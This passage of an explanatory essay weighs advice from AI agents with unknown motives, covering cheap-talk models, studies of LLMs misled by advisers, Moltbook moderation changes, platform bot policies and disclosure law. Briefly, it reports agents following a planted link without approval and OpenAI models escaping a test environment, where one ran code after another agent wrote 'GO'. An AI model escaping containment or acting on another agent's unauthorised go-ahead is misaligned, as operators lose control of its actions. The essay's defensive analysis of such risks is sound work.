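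A question about the product can be more useful than one about the motive. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested chat assistants whose operators had nudged them toward sponsored products. Asking for a comparison table reduced the rate of sponsored recommendations 47-fold on average in ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. The user still doesn't learn what the operator wanted, but the operator's wishes affect the answer much less. Someone reading the post about Larder could ask its author for a table of backup tools with their prices and drawbacks, or ask a model with no connection to the author for the same table.

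## How should a reader treat advice when the motive is unknown?

Readers usually have to decide whether to use a post before anyone has established why the agent wrote it. Often they don't need to know, because the motive doesn't change whether the advice works. A backup protects files whether the agent recommended it to help, to sell something or to collect karma. Sincere advice can also be wrong, as when an agent that means to help posts a faulty command. Readers can judge advice on its merits and ignore the motive only if they are able to check it and will find any fault before it does harm.

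### When the motive matters

Suppose good advice would save a reader *g* hours, bad advice would cost *L* hours, and a check that always gives the right answer takes *c* hours. If the advice is bad with probability *p*, the reader can expect to gain

- (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL* by following it unchecked,
- (1 − *p*)*g* − *c* by checking first,
- 0 by declining it.

Checking the advice is better than following it blindly if *c* is less than *pL*, and better than declining it if *c* is less than (1 − *p*)*g*. The reader's beliefs about the author's motive affect only *p*. The table applies these conditions to three invented cases in which good advice saves two hours.

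| Advice | Loss if bad | Cost of checking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A setting that is easy to undo | 1 hour | 30 minutes | Follow if *p* is below 50%, check up to 75%, decline above that |
| A backup tool that could leak private files, with code that is easy to inspect | 100 hours | 30 minutes | Follow if *p* is below 0.5%, check up to 75%, decline above that |
| The same tool, with code that is hard to inspect | 100 hours | 3 hours | Follow if *p* is below about 2%, otherwise decline |

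If a reader discovers that the author sells the tool, *p* might rise from 1% to 10%. In the first two cases, the reader should still follow the tip about the setting and inspect the simple tool. In the third, the reader should now decline the tool instead of using it. The motive therefore matters most when checking would take more effort than the advice is worth and a mistake would be hard or impossible to undo.

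In practice, checks are also incomplete. A reader who verifies every sentence of a post may still not learn about a free alternative that the seller left out. A reader who checks one claim out of ten has to guess about the other nine, and what the author stands to gain is relevant to that guess.

### How an interest reduces information

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for claims that the speaker loses nothing by making and the listener can't verify. The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its simplest version, an adviser knows the quality of something, such as a tool, on a scale from 0 to 1. The reader knows only that every value on the scale is equally likely. The reader wants to estimate the quality as accurately as possible, while the adviser wants the estimate to be too high by a fixed amount *b*, the bias, which both know.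 Each party's loss is the square of the difference between the reader's estimate and the estimate that party wants.

With a bias of 0.1, the adviser can't credibly report an exact figure. If the reader believed every number, an adviser who saw a quality of 0.5 would report 0.6. The reader would learn to subtract 0.1, the adviser would then add more, and the numbers would stop meaning anything. But a vaguer report can survive. Suppose the adviser says only "poor" or "good", and changes from one to the other at quality *t*. The reader's best estimate is the middle of the range, *t*/2 after "poor" and (1 + *t*)/2 after "good". An adviser who sees a quality of exactly *t* wants an estimate of *t* + *b*, and must find the two answers equally attractive:

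(*t* + *b*) − *t*/2 = (1 + *t*)/2 − (*t* + *b*), so *t* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

With *b* = 0.1, the split between "poor" and "good" is at 0.3. The reader estimates 0.15 after "poor" and 0.65 after "good". An adviser who sees 0.3 wants the reader to estimate 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both estimates. An adviser who sees 0.2 wants an estimate of 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65. That adviser admits that the tool is poor, because "good" would exaggerate its quality more than the adviser wants.

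Three messages are impossible at this bias. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, derives the general rule that each range must be wider than the one below it by 4*b*, which is 0.4 here. Even if the lowest range had no width, the three would add up to 1.2, more than the whole scale. The split reaches zero at a bias of 0.25, and at that bias or above no message is informative. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, gives an equivalent condition for any number of messages, which yields the second column below. The third column compares the reader's average squared error with what it would be without an adviser.

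| Bias | Most messages that can be credible | Reduction in the reader's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0% |

A small bias therefore makes advice less precise but not worthless. It also harms the adviser, who can't fool the reader on average and would do better if forced to report the truth. At a bias of 0.1, the adviser's average loss is about 0.041, compared with 0.01 under complete honesty.

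These are the best outcomes possible in the model. Sobel (2007) points out in *Signaling Games* that even an adviser and a reader with identical interests can fail to communicate. If readers ignore all recommendations, authors have no reason to word them carefully, and readers are then right to ignore them. A site flooded with spam could end up in this state even if many of its agents gave sincere advice.

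An author who wants only attention prefers whichever words draw the most readers, however good or bad the tool is, so unsupported praise gives readers no information about quality. A comparison can still be informative. In an example that Wolitzky discusses, a seller has two goods and earns the same from either. If the seller says only which is better, the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the seller has no reason to lie about the order. An agent that wants karma might also rank two backup tools honestly if either ranking would earn the same number of votes. But Wolitzky warns that this honesty is fragile, because even a slight preference for one answer could determine what the author says. A referral fee from one of the tools would be enough to create such a preference.

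When readers don't know an author's motive, praise is weaker evidence than it would be from a sincere author but stronger than it would be from an attention seeker. Suppose half of all tools are good, a share *s* of authors praise every tool to attract attention, and the rest are sincere and praise only the good ones. If each author reviews one tool, the probability that a praised tool is good is 1/(1 + *s*). This probability is 83% if a fifth of authors seek attention, 67% if half do, and 50% if all do, which is no better than guessing.

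### What makes advice informative again

Costly evidence can help a reader tell good advice from bad, but only if it costs less for authors whose advice is good. Sobel's examples include a manufacturer's warranty, which is cheap to offer on a product that rarely fails. A long, polished post from an AI agent doesn't meet this condition, because it costs a few cents to write whether or not the recommended tool works. An enforceable promise to refund customers would be a better sign.

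Claims that a reader can check are even more useful. Sobel gives the example of a pianist, who can prove a level of skill by playing but can't prove a lack of it, since anyone can play badly on purpose. The seller of a backup tool can demonstrate one successful recovery but not that the tool will never fail. If authors could stay silent but not lie, those with the best products would publish their evidence first. Those with the next best would follow so that readers wouldn't assume their products were worse, and eventually readers could treat silence as a bad sign. On Moltbook that inference is much weaker, because agents leave out details for many other reasons.

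*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) quotes a post that said one of 286 skills on OpenClaw's marketplace was stealing credentials while posing as a weather tool. The post named the file that the skill read and the site that received the data. Its author may have been seeking upvotes, and the post had 4,936, but anyone with the skill's code could check the warning without knowing the author's motive.

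A second adviser can also help. If two advisers know the facts and their biases are small, both may report honestly, because contradictory advice would show the reader that something was wrong, and the reader could respond in a way neither adviser would like. The advisers must act separately for this to work. Ten accounts run by one operator provide only one opinion, and agents that use the same model may repeat the same mistake.

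A reputation encourages honesty if losing it would hurt. An operator who can replace an account in minutes has little to lose, and karma doesn't measure accuracy anyway. Even a valuable reputation doesn't make advice fully informative. *Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2002) models experts who want to appear well informed and whose advice is later compared with what happened. In the model, at most two messages are credible, and they convey the direction of the expert's information but not its strength. A reader might therefore learn from such an expert that a tool is better than expected, but not how much better.

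When an adviser discloses an interest, the reader knows the bias, as the reader does in Crawford and Sobel's model. The reader can then discount the advice moderately if the interest is small, and ignore unsupported praise if it is large. Disclosure doesn't reduce the bias, so a reader who takes it as proof of honesty and becomes less careful would lose the benefit.

### How well AI readers discount interested advice

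Many readers of agents' posts are themselves agents, so it matters whether language models discount advice in this way. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, using short scenarios about finance, property and medicine. In each scenario, a stranger, neighbour, friend or lover recommended an option to the model or its user, and stood to gain between nothing and $1,000. The researchers asked each model how much it trusted the source, how attractive the payment was and how good it thought the option was after the recommendation. They also calculated how much a rational listener with the same views on trust and payment would change its opinion of the option.

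The ratings of GPT-4o and three other large models correlated with the rational answers at 0.79 to 0.91. Correlations were lower for models trained to reason at length (0.33 to 0.72) and for small models (0.29 to 0.61).

The good results didn't carry over to real advertising. Three of the large models read transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the product names removed. Under the ordinary prompt, the correlations between their answers and the rational answers ranged from −0.01 to 0.19. Adding a sentence that told the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the range to 0.03–0.31. With that prompt, the correlations were higher on the shortest quarter of transcripts than on the longest in ten of twelve comparisons, and near zero on both in the other two. Distracting detail may therefore be part of the problem.

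Part of the fall may be due to the sources differing less, which tends to lower correlations even if the reader is equally careful. The scenarios ranged from a lover who wasn't paid to a stranger with $1,000 at stake, while every YouTube channel had a sponsor. The models tested are all now old, and the test measured whether a model's judgements were consistent with one another, not whether they were right about the products.

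*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on tasks where advice affected what they did. The models had to find a safe download among websites carrying viruses, pick the best offer among marketplace listings that included a scam, or choose the code change that fixed a security flaw. Another model, GPT-5, had the right answer and sent them suggestions, under instructions either to help or to mislead.

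Without advice, the agents succeeded about 71% of the time. Misleading advice reduced this by 40.6 percentage points on average, and helpful advice raised it by 19.9. Yet when asked to rate the suggested action from −1 to 1, the models gave harmful suggestions an average of −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. The agents could often tell that a suggestion was bad, but didn't assess it unless asked. Robinson and colleagues suggest that training models to satisfy users may have made them too trusting, though they did not test this.

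Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a sentence in the agent's instructions warning that suggestions could be helpful or manipulative. The second, a "vigilance harness", splits the decision into separate runs of the model. One run extracts the suggested action, another rates it without seeing the adviser's arguments, and a third decides what to do as if there were no adviser. The success rates below follow from the average changes they report.

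| Protection | With a misleading adviser | With a helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning in the instructions | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |

With the harness, agents did almost as well under either adviser as they did alone, which suggests that they mostly ignored advice. The formulas help explain this. Trust in the adviser starts at 0.5, and after a first suggestion with rating *v* it becomes

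trust = 0.5 + 0.25 × *v* × |*v*|.

The harness follows the suggestion instead of the agent's own choice only if trust exceeds the agent's usual success rate, here about 0.71. A helpful suggestion with the average rating of 0.54 raises trust only to 0.57. The harness would follow a suggestion at the first decision only if its rating were above about 0.92.

Such caution is worthwhile only if bad advice is common. If misleading advisers make up a share *m* of all advisers, the harness gains 36.4*m* points and loses 17.2(1 − *m*), so it helps on average once *m* exceeds 32%. The threshold for the warning is 46%. These figures treat all failures as equally serious, and an agent that could leak private files should be cautious at a much lower share. The misleading adviser was also hostile, whereas an agent posting to earn karma may give good advice most of the time.

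### How people compare

People also take motives into account when they can see them. *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025) reviews evidence that people, including young children, are good at tracking how accurate a source has been and are sensitive to its intentions and incentives. In the short scenarios, people's ratings correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with those of the four large models, which suggests that people and these models similarly discount sources that stand to gain.

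The discount applied to deliberate advice can be small. Wu, Liu and colleagues also adapted an experiment in which two players judged the numbers of coloured dots in images. The second player either received advice from the first player or spied on that player's real answer. Human players moved 34% of the way towards the advice and 37% of the way towards the spied answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also trusted the spied answer more, but when they reasoned step by step, they usually moved more than 60% of the way in both cases.

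Participants in these experiments knew about the incentives. In the e-book study, few participants noticed that an agent was promoting sponsored titles, which suggests that people are much worse at detecting an interest nobody has mentioned. Wu, Liu and colleagues did not test people on the YouTube sponsorships, so it is unclear whether people would have done better than the models.

### Advice among agents

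Posts that tell other agents to do something are fairly common on Moltbook. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, searched 39,026 posts for words such as "run", "use", "should" and "steps", and found that 7,173 of them (18.4%) contained at least one. This measure is rough because a harmless remark can contain "use", and the search might miss the post about Larder, since the paper's examples include neither "copy" nor "leave out".

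Replies to these posts were more likely than other replies to contain a warning, which Manik and Wang interpret as agents regulating one another. But they identified warnings by words such as "unsafe" and "risky", which would also appear when an agent agreed with a post about a security risk. Across all posts, endorsements were more common than warnings. The dataset contained only 5,712 comments, about one for every seven posts, so most posts had no recorded warning, whether or not they deserved one. The data don't show whether any agent followed the instructions.

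Discussion on Moltbook seldom tests advice as a good human forum can. Chen and colleagues studied the site as an informal learning community, using 231,080 posts from its first three weeks after removing spam. There were about nine statements for every question. Of 1.55 million comments, 93% responded directly to the post and only 7% to another comment, compared with 30 to 50% on Reddit. An agent that posted a correction in a comment would therefore rarely get a reply. The 93% may be somewhat high because the data included at most the first 100 comments on each post, but the pattern was similar later, when few posts reached that limit.

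Chen and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell whether agents learn anything from one another. Dube and colleagues think what looks like learning may be a short-lived effect of the text in front of an agent. They also classed 47.9% of comments as having little substance, so twenty approving replies may all come from agents that never tried the advice.

Agents do sometimes act on what they read. *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes how researchers at the security company Zenity Labs published posts containing a harmless link. In less than a week, the linked page received visits from more than 1,000 internet addresses in over 70 countries. Many agents evidently followed a stranger's link without anyone's approval, although an address isn't always a separate agent and nobody knows how many agents read the posts and ignored the link. They could not have relied on votes as a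 warning, because one of the posts had 35 upvotes, 14 of which came from accounts that Zenity Labs controlled.

In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and communicated through an improvised message board. According to Robinson and colleagues, one agent had reasoned that it should not harm outside systems. Another then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and ran the code, although nothing showed that the other agent was entitled to give it.

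### Checking a post in order of cost

Readers can't investigate every post thoroughly. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) recommends "calibrated vigilance", which means scrutinising a claim in proportion to how unreliable it is likely to be. The level of scrutiny should also depend on the stakes, as the earlier calculation shows. The procedure below starts with the steps that take the least effort, and a reader can stop as soon as the answer is clear enough for the decision. The last column applies the procedure to the post that recommends nightly backups of an agent's memory files and names Larder as the tool.

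| Step | What to do | Result for the Larder post |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Write down what the post asks readers to believe and do, without its tone, votes or claims of expertise | Two claims: private nightly backups without keys are wise, and Larder makes them safely |
| 2. Find who gains | Look for a product, referral code or token, and for the owner of any linked page | Nobody in particular gains from backups, but Larder's seller gains from the second claim |
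| 3. Check one specific | Choose the detail that would do most harm if it were false | Whether Larder's documentation and code really exclude keys |
| 4. Seek an independent source | Find someone with no link to the author who had access to the facts | OpenClaw's documentation supports private backups without keys, and recommends Git |
| 5. Test reversibly | Try the advice where a failure can't reach anything valuable | Run Larder on a folder of invented notes and a fake key |
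| 6. Decline | Do without the advice if the remaining doubt outweighs the benefit | Back up with Git and leave Larder alone |

The first step is to set aside anything that shouldn't affect the decision. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), a study of how agents respond to pressure from users, starts from the principle that claimed expertise, consensus and repetition carry no weight when an agent can't verify them and the source has no record of reliability. Judging each claim separately also keeps a reader from accepting Larder because the advice about backups is sound, or rejecting that advice because someone is selling Larder.

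The reader asks early who gains from the advice because the answer can show which claim to check, even if it doesn't settle the motive. Even when there is no sign of a seller, Larder could leak files through an honest mistake, so the third step is still necessary. A correct detail supports only the claim it belongs to. A seller can describe a tool's commands accurately and still be wrong about where it sends the files.

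The test has to include restoring the files, since a backup that can't be restored is useless. The reader should also check what Larder uploaded. If the fake key is there, the tool has failed with little harm done. If it isn't, the tool has passed once, but a later version could work differently, and a malicious one could be designed to leave keys alone until it had real files. Uploading an agent's actual memory can't be undone, so it should come last.

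An operator can give an agent the same procedure, but should separate reading from acting. One run could extract the claim, and another could assess the proposed action without access to the post's arguments, as in the vigilance harness. Neither run should be able to install software or send files. The agent could then report the result to its operator, who would decide whether to try the tool.

A reader needs less evidence to decline advice than to accuse its author. A moderator who wrongly flags a post can penalise an innocent agent, but a reader who ignores sincere advice loses only its benefit. Larder might save ten minutes for someone who already backs up with Git. If a leak would take 100 hours to deal with, using the tool unchecked makes sense only if the chance of a leak is below about 0.17%. Inspecting the tool first would take half an hour, which is more time than it could save.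 That reader should decline even if the author is probably sincere.

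## Which platform and legal rules reduce attention-seeking posts?

A doubtful post stays in the feed after a careful reader ignores it, so other readers have to judge it too. Platforms and lawmakers can act earlier by limiting how much an account posts, requiring authors to disclose conflicts of interest, or reducing what authors are paid for attracting attention. They often announce such rules, but there is little evidence of the effects. The most detailed record comes from Moltbook.

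### Six rule changes on Moltbook

Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files from 30 January to 5 March 2026 and identified six changes. They measured activity on the site for seven days before and after each change, though they had only four days of data after the last one.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
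| 5 February | Agents visit every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Posts with any comment: 90.1% → 32.0% |
| 8 February | In their first 24 hours, agents may make 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community | First-day posts and comments per new agent: 32.91 → 3.96 (−88%) |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the general community | Crypto posts there per day: 24,055 → 4,167 (−83%) |
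| 25 February | Verification puzzles, and looser rules on following | Posts per day: 12,176 → 31,629 (+160%); flagged as spam: 8.3% → 15.6% |
| About 1 March | New checklist, with a rule against posting merely because time has passed | Posts per day: 33,868 → 17,616 (−48%) |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints work and soft guidance does not. But no group of agents kept the old rules for comparison, and four of the five intervals between changes were shorter than seven days. The week before or after one change often included another, so it is hard to tell what caused the differences.

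### Caps on new agents

The 88% fall in first-day activity was almost entirely a fall in comments. New agents averaged 3.78 posts on their first day before the caps and 3.57 afterwards, while their comments fell from about 29 to 0.4. Far more agents joined in the second week (68,629 compared with 24,478), so the total number of first-day posts rose from about 93,000 to 245,000 despite the caps.

The average of 3.57 posts is also higher than the limit of three, so either many agents broke the limit or the study's "first day" doesn't match the 24 hours in the rule.

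Ordinary agents reaching a limit of 20 comments cannot explain such a large drop. New agents averaged 0.4 comments, so fewer than 2% of them can have reached the limit. The limit could still explain the drop if a few new agents had previously written thousands of comments each. Otherwise, most new agents must have commented less for some other reason. Many may have come to claim tokens, which requires posts but no comments. The earlier week also included an exceptional day with 2.2 million comments. The median number of comments per new agent would help separate these explanations.

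### The ban on crypto promotion

The change of 14 February, which Zerhoudi and colleagues call a content filter, was a sentence in an instruction file: "Do NOT post cryptocurrency promotion, NFT, or financial spam in m/general." Nothing in their description suggests that Moltbook's server rejected such posts. The rule depended on agents reading the file and complying, and a script that only published token claims would not have needed to read it.

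Crypto posts made up 40.5% of the general community's posts before the ban and 35.7% afterwards. These shares imply that the community's total fell from about 59,400 posts a day to 11,700. Posts on other subjects, which the ban didn't cover, therefore fell by 79%, from about 35,300 a day to 7,500. If crypto posts had fallen by the same proportion, there would have been about 5,100 a day. The actual figure was 4,167, which is 18% lower. That 18% is a better estimate of what the ban might have achieved than the full 83% fall in crypto posts.

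Most of the overall fall probably occurred because a surge in posting ended. On 11 and 12 February, agents published up to 148,897 posts a day, mostly in bulk, so the week before the ban was a very unusual baseline. Even the remaining 18% may not be due to the ban, since token claims could have declined faster than other posts once the surge ended.

Deleting posts changed the mix of posts much more. Chen and colleagues collected posts on 9 February and again later, so they could see which ones Moltbook had removed. Of 79,227 posts from 7 to 9 February, the site deleted 54,914 (69.3%). Of all the deleted posts they found, 86.8% contained keywords associated with spam, mainly token operations. If that proportion also applied to those three days, spam fell from about 60% of the posts to 1%. However, token claims are easy to recognise because they follow a fixed format. Deletion would be much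 less effective against a plausible tip posted to win karma. Agents may also have read the spam before the site deleted it.

### Puzzles before posting

The puzzles were meant to keep people out, so they didn't test why an agent was posting. Wilson and colleagues, whose agents had to solve them in the spring, describe arithmetic problems written in words and broken up with stray symbols. An agent had to find two numbers and an operation, then submit the answer to two decimal places within five minutes. A post stayed hidden from the public until the agent solved the puzzle, and ten failures led to suspension.

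After 25 February, posts rose by 160% and the share flagged as spam almost doubled, so Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that verification failed to reduce spam. But the share of posts that had passed verification fell from 60.3% to 27.6%, while the share still waiting rose from 28.7% to 66.8%. Verified posts therefore rose by only 19%, from about 7,300 to 8,700 a day. If most of the additional spam was among the waiting posts, the verification puzzle may have kept it from many readers. The study doesn't report the spam rate among verified posts, which would settle this. But Zerhoudi and colleagues could collect the waiting posts through Moltbook's public interface, so agents using that interface may also have seen them.

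It is also unclear what changed on 25 February. More than 70% of posts from the previous week had already passed or failed verification, which suggests that some check existed before the instruction file mentioned it. Moltbook also switched from advising agents to be very selective about whom they follow to advising them to follow freely at the same time, so the study can't separate the effects of the two changes.

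Requiring a puzzle for each post makes posting slightly more expensive for scripts, which otherwise wouldn't need a language model. If solving one took 500 tokens at $3 per million, 1,000 posts would cost an extra $1.50. That might discourage someone who posts to claim nearly worthless crypto tokens, but it would add little to the costs of an agent that already uses a model to write posts.

### Do hard limits work where advice fails?

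The six changes don't fully support the conclusion. The comment limit of 31 January was a hard constraint but had no visible effect. Of the falls in posting that Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute to a single change, the largest followed a new checklist, which consisted of instructions. They count the checklist as a hard constraint because it reduced posting, but this classifies the rule partly by its result.

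Some of the 48% drop in daily posts may also be the fading of a surge that began after 25 February. The 17,616 posts a day that followed the new checklist were still 45% above the 12,176 a day in the week before the surge. The checklist also had an explicit step for agents to prioritize replies on their own posts, but participation by authors didn't rise, so explicit steps evidently don't always work.

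A rate limit enforced by the server applies to every account, whatever its instructions. When Wilson and colleagues' agents reached Moltbook's rate limits, their sessions kept running but produced no visible posts or comments. A rule in a file affects only agents that read the file, and any operator could give its agents its own checklist, as Wilson and colleagues did. Advice against needless posting is therefore likely to restrain cooperative agents more than those whose operators want attention.

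Moltbook could easily run a proper test of its rules. Because agents fetch the checklist from its server, the site could send the new version to a random half of them and the old version to the rest. It would need to measure more than the number of posts, because a rule that halves sincere and attention-seeking posts alike gives readers no more reason to trust the posts that remain.

### Limits per account and limits per operator

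A daily cap on posts per account can reduce the share of attention-seeking posts if the accounts that write them post much more than others. Suppose 90 sincere agents each post twice a day and 10 attention-seeking agents each post 50 times. The attention-seeking agents write 500 of the 680 posts, or 74%. With a cap of three posts a day, they write 30 of 210, or 14%. But if the operator of each attention-seeking agent opens ten more accounts, the group can publish 330 posts a day, and its share rises to 65%.

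Caps therefore depend on limiting how many accounts one operator can run. Moltbook allows one agent per person and enforces this through ownership of an X account. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only eight of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents controlled more than one agent, and they conclude that there were no bot farms. This is weak evidence, because one person can own many X accounts, and 71.1% of the accounts in the data had neither a profile picture nor a biography. Wilson and colleagues also mention online reports of agents creating more agents that could pass the ownership check.

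### What Reddit has announced and measured

Sites built for people usually ask first whether an account is automated. Reddit set out its approach on 25 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026), Reddit planned to put an [App] label on permitted automation, remove harmful bots, use human checks for suspicious accounts and make reporting easier for users. It was already removing an average of 100,000 accounts a day.

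Reddit's humanness checks establish less than proof of identity would. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* describes passkeys and Face ID as the first methods, used only in "rare" cases. A passkey requires a physical action, but PPC Land points out that it can't show whether several accounts belong to different people. An operator could also pass the check personally and then let an agent continue posting. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the site had no plans to act against AI-written text that people post.

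Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026) reports results Reddit published in July, which show automated systems blocking 23 million spam views a day, catching about 25,000 posts and comments, and cancelling nearly 2 million inauthentic votes. The first two figures imply about 920 blocked views per post or comment, which must be an estimate because those views never happened.

Reddit also reported that users' exposure to spam had fallen by 20%. Engadget compares January to March 2026 with the previous three months, while Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*, reports a change from the year before. If Engadget's dates are right, the new label and human checks can explain almost none of the fall, because Reddit announced them only six days before the period ended. Reddit's AI detection systems may have caused the fall, but the figure is Reddit's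 own and has no comparison group. Successful stealth marketing is also hard to count, because Reddit would first have to recognise it as spam.

Some brands now also post on Reddit so that chatbots will mention them, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026). A person who asks a chatbot for a backup tool may receive the planted advice without seeing the account that posted it, the account's label or any replies that questioned the advice.

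Planting a post is cheap. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) cites a seller's price of two cents an upvote and estimates that 40 cents' worth, or 20 votes, is enough to lift a post into the range that chatbots quote. If Reddit cancelled a share *q* of bought votes, the cost would become

40 cents ÷ (1 − *q*).

If Reddit cancelled half of the purchased votes, the effective price of each remaining vote would rise to 80 cents, and cancelling 90% would raise it to $4. A company could still find that price worthwhile for one recommendation. Reddit would discourage vote buying much more if it also removed the post or the account, since an old account with a believable history costs more to replace.

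### X, Digg and other sites

X has acted against automated replies, payments for engagement bait and suspicious accounts. In July 2026, it removed 42,000 chatbot accounts, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). That month, it also began using its AI model Grok to find accounts that solicit engagement and exclude them from revenue sharing (Hutchinson, *X updates its engagement bait detection*, 2026). In October, it added a "liveness" check to test whether a person runs a suspicious profile (Hutchinson, *X adds liveness check to counter bots*, 2026).

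Excluding accounts from payment addresses attention-seeking most directly, because it removes a reward while leaving the post up. An agent that asks for replies only to earn money would have no reason to ask. But Wu, Ng and colleagues found that direct requests are a small part of what attracts engagement on LinkedIn. An operator could drop the request, keep the dramatic story and remain eligible for payment.

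The number of removed accounts is a poor measure of how much users' feeds improved, because operators can open new accounts and change tactics. For 24 hours in July, X posted live updates on its campaign against chatbot spam. *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* (Montti, 2026) treats these updates as a view of how the spam evolved as X responded.

Rules at other large sites target similar behaviour. LinkedIn's user agreement prohibits bots from creating, liking or commenting on posts. YouTube clarified in July 2025 that mass-produced and repetitive videos can't earn money, whether or not AI made them. Meta announced the same month that Facebook accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's work would lose reach and payments. It said it had acted against about 500,000 accounts for spam and fake engagement in the first half of 2025. That number measures enforcement and,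 like X's 42,000, doesn't show that users saw fewer such posts.

Digg relaunched its news-sharing site, where users' votes decided what others saw, but closed it in early 2026. Engadget attributes the closure to bot-driven spam. A new site may be especially vulnerable because it has few real users to outvote the bots and little history to help identify them. But one closure can't show which rule would have prevented it, and a young site can also fail for commercial reasons.

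### What the law requires

Most laws that mention bots or AI-generated text require disclosure that a machine wrote or sent a message. Consumer law more often deals with who benefits from the message. The table shows how the main rules apply to agents' posts.

| Rule | Applies from | Main requirement | What readers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026, with a later date for some existing systems | Tell people when they are dealing with AI; mark or label certain AI-generated content | That AI was involved |
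| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | December 2007 | Traders may not pose as consumers or hide a commercial purpose | That someone is selling |
| US endorsement guides | Revised in 2023 | Disclose connections that could affect how people judge an endorsement | The endorser's interest |
| US rule on reviews and testimonials | 21 October 2024 | No fake reviews, and no trade in fake followers or likes to misrepresent influence for commercial purposes | Nothing directly, but it bans some deception |
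| California's bot law | 1 July 2019 | No bots that hide what they are in order to deceive people into a purchase or a vote | That the account is a bot |

The AI Act divides its duties between providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. Providers must design systems that talk directly with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. They must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. A 2026 amendment gave providers of systems already on the market a few more months to comply with the marking duty. Deployers must disclose that AI generated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. That duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

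A security warning that an agent posts without review might fall under this last duty, while an ordinary backup tip probably wouldn't. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so it would leave out many hobbyists on Moltbook. And readers of a site for agents already know that AI wrote most of the posts.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) comes closer to addressing a post's purpose. Under its endorsement guides, which explain how it applies the general ban on deceptive practices, an endorser with a financial or other material connection to a seller should disclose it clearly if readers wouldn't expect it. The 2023 revision also covers endorsers that only appear to be people, such as computer-generated influencers. If Larder's seller had an agent recommend the tool to American consumers as though the agent were independent,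 the seller would be taking a legal risk even if everything the agent said about the tool were true.

The FTC's rule on reviews also prohibits testimonials that misrepresent whether the supposed customer exists or has used the product. If a company had an agent post "I have used Larder for a week" in the name of an invented customer, that would be a clear violation. It is less clear how the rule applies when the account is openly an agent, since readers might not take the statement for a consumer's experience. The law is also less settled when only other agents read the post, even if they later buy something for their operators.

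California's law has similar limits. It applies only to bots that communicate with people on sites with at least 10 million monthly visitors from the United States, and only when there is an intent to deceive. A bot complies if it clearly discloses that it is a bot, and it doesn't have to disclose who sent it. Utah and Maine have also passed laws on disclosing the use of AI when dealing with consumers.

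None of these rules requires an agent to disclose that it wants votes, so an agent could post sound advice on backups to gain karma without saying so. Seeking attention is generally legal if nobody is selling anything and the post contains no false claims.

### Why an AI label doesn't disclose purpose

Huffman described Reddit's label as a way to know "you're interacting with a machine, not a person" (announcement quoted in Social Media Today). This helps people who want a human opinion, but an agent would carry the same label whether it posted a fix to save others trouble or to sell a product.

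Labels could even make attention-seeking accounts look better by comparison. Developers register for the [App] label, and honest developers have more reason to do so than those whose agents pose as satisfied customers. If 60% of sincere agents and only 10% of covert promoters carried the label, the odds that an unlabelled agent was a covert promoter would be 2.25 times (0.90 ÷ 0.40) the odds for agents overall. Readers can't use this because they don't know which unlabelled accounts are agents. Many would assume an account without the label was a person with no reason to promote anything.

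When an account registers, a platform could ask for a disclosure such as "my operator sells Larder" and show it beside every post that links to the product, so that readers can allow for the interest. Operators could lie, but a moderator could investigate the disclosure, and a false one would be a clearer reason to remove the account than a guess about its intent. Disclosure would not catch agents that want only karma. A site could make karma less worth pursuing by hiding scores or giving votes less influence over the feed.

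### The case against strict rules

Strict rules inevitably silence some sincere accounts. If 1% of the 100,000 accounts that Reddit removes each day were legitimate, it would wrongly remove 1,000 accounts a day. The true error rate is unknown. Moltbook's mass deletion may also have removed useful posts. Of the 57,093 deleted posts that Chen and colleagues examined, 7,524 didn't match their spam keywords, though some of these were probably spam that used other words. Questioning accounts first would not prevent every mistake, because Bot-Mod, the system in *Moderation by Interrogation*, still flagged 7 to 9% of innocent cases.

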